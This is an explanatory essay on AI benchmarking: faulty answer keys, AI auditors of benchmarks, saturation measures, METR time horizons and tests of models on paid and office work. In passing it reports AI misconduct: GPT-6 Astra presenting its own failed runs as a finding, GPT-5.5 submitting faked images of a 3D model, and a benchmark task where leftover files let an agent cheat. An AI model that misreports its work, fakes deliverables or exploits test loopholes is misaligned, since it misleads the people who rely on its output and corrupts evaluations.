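This was a severe test because it left out all the models between the worst half and the best 30%. A developer would normally include the best existing models, so a new release would differ less from the models already included. But people most want accurate scores for models that are better than all earlier ones, and past results predict those scores least accurately.

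Later papers defend careful selection. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that it clearly beats random sampling when the researchers have detailed scores and a sufficiently varied set of earlier models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests subsets of 5% to 15% of the items and deliberately draws its earlier models from the whole range of scores. Those conditions favor good estimates, but no set of earlier models can include one better than the best so far. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use disagreement between several predictors as one sign that a prediction may be wrong, which could help a tester decide when to pay for a full run.

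### Wrong keys, weak graders and broken environments

A cheap estimate is of little use if the full score is wrong. In one question from MMMU-Pro, a test with images, the model is shown Fra Angelico's fresco of the Annunciation and must identify the kind of place it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace as correct. He painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that answers correctly loses a point.

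In agent benchmarks, the instructions, reference solution, scoring program and computer environment also have to agree with each other. In April 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described BenchGuard, a tool that gives all four to a language model and asks it to look for contradictions. The team first tried it on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to check. It led them to 12 faulty tasks, all of which the benchmark's developers confirmed. In one, the instructions and the reference solution named different data files. Another asked for drugs as chemical formulas written in text, but the scoring program looked for their names.

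Tu and colleagues then checked 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, in which experts had separately found 24 faults. Five language models together identified 20 of these exactly and another three roughly. The best single model identified 13. All five also flagged a reference solution that dropped two samples without warning, which the experts had not mentioned.

The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Of the 272 findings that did not match a known fault, people judged only 24 to be strong evidence of a new fault, and those 24 concerned five tasks.

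The second audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026), was far larger. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, and reported major faults in 25.7% of the items and only minor faults in another 15.1%. A fault was major if the scoring was unfair or a competent reader could not tell what the test required. The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety.

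Fault rates varied just as much among famous benchmarks. The auditor reported major faults in 5 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On two less familiar safety benchmarks, it objected to 115 of 116 items and 197 of 200. Rates this high may come from one fault repeated throughout a benchmark, or from the auditor misinterpreting the benchmark. The overall 25.7% is not the rate for all existing items, because the researchers checked 200 items from a collection of 1.1 million and 200 from a collection of 201.

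### How far the audit findings hold up

Human reviewers examined 56 of the major findings and fully agreed with 73% of them, or 91% including partial agreement. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of the items would have a real major fault. But the reviewed findings came from only 12 prominent benchmarks, which did not include the ones with the most extreme rates.

The auditor also missed some of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had independently fixed. When its audit included records of agents' runs, it found 14 of the problems exactly and three more roughly. Those it missed included a task in which leftover files let an agent cheat. The auditor did flag both tasks that OpenAI used as examples when explaining why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

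Wang and colleagues then recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the leader's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1% without tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% without those with any fault. The top three systems kept their places, but some lower-ranked systems moved by as many as eight places. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing tasks with any fault moved one system from seventh place to second.

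These changes show the effect of removing tasks, not repairing them. Hard tasks often have complicated instructions, so an auditor may flag more of them, and removing hard tasks raises scores even if nothing is wrong with them. A fairer test would separately remove the same number of unflagged tasks with similar pass rates and compare the two rises in score.

ScienceAgentBench provides some evidence on the effect of repairs. Its team released a corrected version after checking problems that BenchGuard had flagged, and five reported scores changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points. These changes are much smaller than those on the other two benchmarks, but four of the five scores were below 15%, and a model that fails most tasks gains little from fixes to a few of them.

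### How a 5% fault rate affects close scores

Faulty items distort comparisons most when models make few mistakes of their own. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 950 are sound and 50 have the wrong answer in the key. Model A answers 98% of the sound items correctly and model B 96%, so B makes twice as many mistakes on them. If neither model ever gives the wrong answer in the key, both are marked wrong on all 50 faulty items, and their scores are 93.1% and 91.2%. B then appears to make only 28% more mistakes than A, because 50 of A's 69 apparent mistakes come from the faulty items.

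The order can also change if one model tends to give the same wrong answers as the key:

| | Correct on 950 sound items | Matches the key on 50 faulty items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 | 0 | 93.1% |
| Model B | 912 | 0 | 91.2% |
| Model B, sharing some of the key's mistakes | 912 | 20 | 93.2% |

In general, the difference between two scores is

0.95 × (difference on sound items) + 0.05 × (difference on faulty items)

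so the faulty items can shift a lead by up to five points. Pure luck would seldom shift it that far. If both models guessed among four options on the faulty items, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.4 points, much less than A's lead of 1.9. The real danger is that a model shares the mistakes in the key.

As with other shared errors, expanding the suite to 100,000 items with the same fault rate would give the same wrong winner. This fault rate is not unusually high, since an earlier re-examination of MMLU, which Wang and colleagues cite, found errors in 6.49% of the items it checked.

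### AI as writer, checker and test-taker

The case for using many tasks is stronger now that checking them is cheap. Wang and colleagues paid about $0.60 per item, so checking 10,000 items would cost about $6,000. Tu and colleagues paid $14.38 to have five models check 50 tasks, less than a tenth of the median cost of running one agent on 50 SWE-bench tasks. BenchGuard also suggests a repair for each fault. Kaggle already lets users have an AI agent write a task, and Tu and colleagues propose that other models check such tasks before publication.

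The time people spend on checking is harder to reduce. Sorting the unmatched findings for 50 BIXBench tasks took just under an hour. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take up to 200 hours. Tu and colleagues still want a person to approve every repair, because a repair changes what the task tests.

A more serious objection is that models can share mistakes. If one model writes an answer key and a related model checks it, the checker may miss an error that both models make, and a third model from the same family then gains points for repeating it. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in grading, where AI judges tend to favor answers from models similar to themselves.

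BenchGuard's results give a rough idea of how often AI auditors miss the same faults. Each of the five models exactly identified between 8 and 13 of BIXBench's 24 known faults. If their misses had been independent, about one fault would have been missed by all five. In fact four were, although three of those were near misses. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because the models came from only three companies and some faults may be hard for anyone to see. It does suggest that adding more AI auditors helps less than one would expect from their individual results.

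The models did have different strengths. Only GPT-5.4 noticed graders that accepted just one of several valid methods, and only Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that answers from a test set had leaked into one ScienceAgentBench task. A dozen faults also survived several rounds of review by human experts. Tu and colleagues think authors often leave out steps that seem obvious to them, which would explain how the experts missed these faults.

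The risk is smallest when the correct answer does not depend on a model's opinion, as with generated questions about pictures whose contents are already known, and greatest in subjects such as medicine or safety, where a language model may have to judge a long answer. AI-written tasks seem a reasonable way to expand tests of arithmetic or programming if someone checks the scoring programs. For open-ended work, a smaller set of tasks with independent human checks is still safer.

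### What a decisive audit would need to find

Existing audits mostly show that AI can find faults in tasks written by people. To test whether it can also keep thousands of AI-written tasks correct, researchers could have models from several companies write tasks, then have other models check and repair them. Human experts would examine a random sample of the repaired tasks without knowing which models had written or checked them. If they examined 300 tasks and found no faults, the share of faulty tasks in the whole set would very probably be below 1%, which is low enough for most comparisons between models.

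The researchers should also plant errors before the checking begins, including false claims that one company's models are known to make. This would show whether a checker misses more errors when it comes from the same model family as the writer.

Finally, they could test the leading models on the tasks before and after the experts' corrections. If the rankings changed no more than they do when someone resamples the items, the remaining faults would hardly matter and large AI-written suites would deserve trust. If the corrections lowered models' scores mainly on tasks that related models had written and checked, adding more such tasks would only make a biased ranking look more precise.

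## What rising scores show about progress and real work

Even a suite with correct answer keys eventually saturates, and developers switch to a harder test, where scores start low and climb again. Ten years of AI progress therefore look like a series of rising curves on different tests. These curves are hard to combine into one account of how fast models are improving, and it is harder still to work out what they mean for people's jobs.

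### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appeared in highly cited papers or in at least five reports from developers, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages.

For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error:

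SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the five best models have almost the same score, and close to 0 when the gap between them is large compared with the noise. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, n, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate. If a test has 400 questions and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the formula treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 9.5 points and an index of 0.84.

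Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of these scored at least 0.9. The share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also checked which features of a benchmark went with lower saturation:

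| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | 4 secret, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Open answers instead of fixed options | 31 open, 28 fixed | No clear difference |
| Questions not built from templates | 46 without, 14 with | No clear difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Questions chosen by experts | Not stated | Less saturated at similar ages |
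| More test questions | All 60 | Less saturated |

The finding on secret questions is based on only four benchmarks, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The advantage of expert selection is also uncertain, because the groups differed considerably in age.

The advantage of longer tests is partly built into the index, since a larger n lowers the standard error. If the formula counted all 400 questions in the example, the same four-point gap would give an index of 0.03 instead of 0.84. When Akhtar and colleagues counted questions in full, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

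The index also ignores how high the scores are. If the five best models scored between 48% and 52% on those 400 questions, the index would be 0.94, higher than for the models scoring around 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that the scores of better models may spread out again, but they do not distinguish it from saturation near the top in their count of 29.

### When saturation means success

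Akhtar and colleagues do not consider saturation bad in itself. If a test is valid and the best models score near its maximum, the models can do the task, which is what the test's makers hoped for. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks that even a test that models solve on the day it is released is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a result.

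MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch developed with METR, requires a model to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. The model can run the original program but can't read its code. Tom Adamczewski designed the benchmark to be very hard. Before its release, models had solved a task that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

The clearest example of a solved task comes from Epoch. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the staff's regular work. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. The staff now partly automate that step.

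Dropping solved tasks makes progress harder to see in an average. Suppose a model scores 95% on one task and 60% on each of nine others, for a mean of 63.5%. If the organisers replace the solved task with a new one on which the model scores 10%, its mean falls to 55%, even though the model has not changed.

New tests also tend to differ in kind from older ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic design as a text-only task that is easy to grade and that an expert can do better than a model within a few hours. GPQA followed this design and lasted about two years, but Epoch now recommends giving up at least one of these features. In one experiment, Epoch staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. Scores on such different tests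 cannot be plotted on one curve, so a model that gets 95% on GPQA and 40% on the furniture test has not necessarily become worse.

We can define progress without a common scale as models passing a growing list of tests while still passing the old ones. Evaluators then have to keep running the old tests, because Microsoft's EUREKA study found that new versions of a model sometimes fail items that earlier versions got right. The list shows that models can do more than before, but not how fast they are improving.

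### Why ten points are not always the same gain

To measure speed, a point has to be worth the same everywhere on the scale. Compare a rise from 50% to 60% with a rise from 89% to 99%:

| | 50% to 60% | 89% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers per 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes per 100 | 50 to 40 | 11 to 1 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Chance of 20 correct steps in a row | Below 0.01% before and after | 10% to 82% |

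The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is the scale behind the S-shaped curves in the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, the second rise is six times as large as the first. It is also much more valuable to someone who wants a model to complete a 20-step job without a mistake. But a chemist who uses a model to suggest compounds, and can cheaply test each one, gets ten more good suggestions per hundred from either rise. The value of a point depends on the use, so neither percentage points nor log-odds measure it correctly for every use.

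In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal steps in capability. A score has to reflect the ability the test was meant to measure, and that ability has to reflect what people care about. Both relationships can be approximate if we only want a ranking. Someone who beats you on a maths test is probably better at maths. But the relationships have to be almost exact for the size of a gap to be meaningful, and nobody thinks that someone who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Lewis compares AI with football, where we can time a player's sprint but have no unit of footballing ability.

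The problem is most striking for METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, this update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis also found that the horizon roughly doubled with every extra six percentage points on METR's tasks. Progress that looks steady when plotted as scores therefore looks explosive when plotted as minutes.

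Lewis suspects that the curve rises exponentially mainly because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. For example, a question that takes a mathematics student an afternoon would take most people weeks. If this is right, a model that improves steadily would pass tasks of exponentially increasing length.

A reader of the essay replied that engineers rarely need a true scale. They list the results they want and the things they can measure, build a model that predicts the results from the measurements, and keep checking it. This answers much of Lewis's objection. A hospital does not need to know whether one AI model is "twice as capable" as another if their scores reliably predict how many letters the staff will have to rewrite. Saying that AI models now complete a kind of job they failed last year does not require a scale with equal steps either. But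 the reply works only if test scores do predict useful results.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure was a step in this direction, because hours of human work mean something to an employer. People with suitable skills first do each task, and the time they take is its difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve like the Epoch index's, but with the logarithm of time:

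chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon at a 50% success rate, and α is again the slope.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

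METR had to add those tasks because models had outgrown the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). On the old suite, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, but the tasks changed in between, so it is hard to tell which of Cotra's two opinions was right.

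The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The check could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

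Familiarity with a task can matter even more. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors at maintaining METR's software. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours may therefore take one hour for the employee whom an AI system would replace.

METR also tried tasks without clear right answers, and models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it risky to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of any office job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often use it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

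### Paid projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, and 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes its design. The index has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

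The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether progress accelerated depends on how one measures it:

| | October 2025 to July 2026 | July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
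| Points gained per month | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Log-odds gained per month | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Time for the score to double | 3.0 months | 2.9 months |

Progress was almost four times as fast in the second period when measured in points, about 30% faster in log-odds, and practically unchanged in doubling time. The score can double at most once more, to 83%, because it cannot exceed 100%.

The agents also changed between these dates, along with the models inside them. In July, a second AI agent checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other models up to $50. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. An agent that spent $150 on every project would cost about $930 per accepted project at a 16.1% success rate and about $360 at 41.3%. The higher success rate could therefore take an agent from costing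 more than a freelancer to costing less, provided that checking the failures is cheap.

Checking the work still takes human effort. When the organisers replaced the human reviewers with AI graders, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold, although they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

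新智元 adds that programming tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but that this pattern did not hold for the index's projects. A model's time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs it can do.

GDPval, from OpenAI, covers a wide range of office work with much more self-contained tasks. The model gets an assignment and the documents it needs, can search the web, and usually produces a written document that people grade. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski describes it as an attempt to find an early sign of automation that did not seem to match productivity statistics. Burnham thinks this was too much to expect. GDPval was already close to saturation, which is good evidence that models can write a self-contained report. But real jobs also involve finding out what the assignment is and which documents matter. In Burnham's view, models that do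 well on GDPval could change how office workers spend their day without replacing them, as has happened in programming.

### From scores to useful work

Epoch's tests on its own work show that a model can score high and still produce unusable work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Yet Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

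In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard. The index may still rank the models correctly, but the model in first place is not necessarily ready to work alone. Another employer might also accept work that Epoch, a small research organisation with high standards, would send back.

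Scores on one benchmark often predict scores on another, and Zhu found that this extends to tests modelled on paid work. The evidence on productivity is much weaker. Lewis reports that the longest time horizon rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the measured effect of AI tools on productivity in METR's studies of software engineers went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. Two studies are too few to estimate how much productivity rises with each extra hour of time horizon.

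Real work can also change without scores rising any faster. Lewis thinks coding agents have changed software engineering considerably, while the time horizon curve stayed on trend. Earlier models may already have been good enough, and engineers may have needed time and better software to use them.

According to Newsroom America, METR's November assessment suggested that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. That would be a very large effect on real work, but outsiders can't check how it relates to test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

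Lewis considers economic figures such as revenue and employment the least bad summary of AI's importance, because people already care about them. But these figures arrive late and are no safer to extrapolate. One reader noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would match the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### Picking one test or looking at them all

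With so many tests, almost anyone can find a number to support their opinion. In November 2026, an enthusiast could truthfully say that AI's success on freelance projects had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, and a sceptic could answer, just as truthfully, that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee. A company can also look for tests that favour its product and report only those results.

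Test makers have good reasons to disagree about which work to test, which adds to the number of benchmarks to choose from. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think benchmarks such as GDPval are wrong to choose fields by their place in the overall economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. A reader who thinks government work matters more has no reason to accept that ranking.

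The opposite view is that many tests together are the best evidence of progress we have. Models have improved on METR's software tasks and on freelance projects, and they now score near the maximum on many older exams. It is hard to think of one trick that would fool both a program checking code and a person inspecting architectural drawings.

Some of this agreement is automatic, though. Researchers usually publish tests that current models fail, and a score that starts near zero has little room to move except up. Scores on different tests may also rise for the same reason. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of rising even if models have not become more useful. If those chances are independent, all ten will rise about once in ten million tries. If they all depend on the same thing, such as extra training on problems with checkable answers, all ten will rise 20% of the time.

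Lewis and Epoch disagree about a real case of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Lewis replies that two of these measures, the Epoch index and time horizons, may share a distortion. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested reasoning, and on average their scores rose about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as those of older benchmarks. METR's longer tasks may similarly separate models more sharply than its short ones. Steady improvement could then look like acceleration on both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch designed its formula to allow for steeper benchmarks. Epoch also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check than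 programming and mathematics.

Tests can mislead researchers even when they really do agree. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, a method called the support vector machine looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers moved towards it. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, once they had more data and faster chips. The earlier scores were a poor guide to which method was worth developing, even though they fairly reflected which worked better at the time.

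Agreement between tests is most convincing when the tests would go wrong for different reasons. Higher scores on two automatically scored coding tests may both come from the same training. Gains that appear on coding tests, on freelance projects judged by people, and in the work employers give to models are much harder to explain away. By that standard, there is strong evidence that models have become more useful but weak evidence of how much, because the measures use different units and few have been checked against what people get done.
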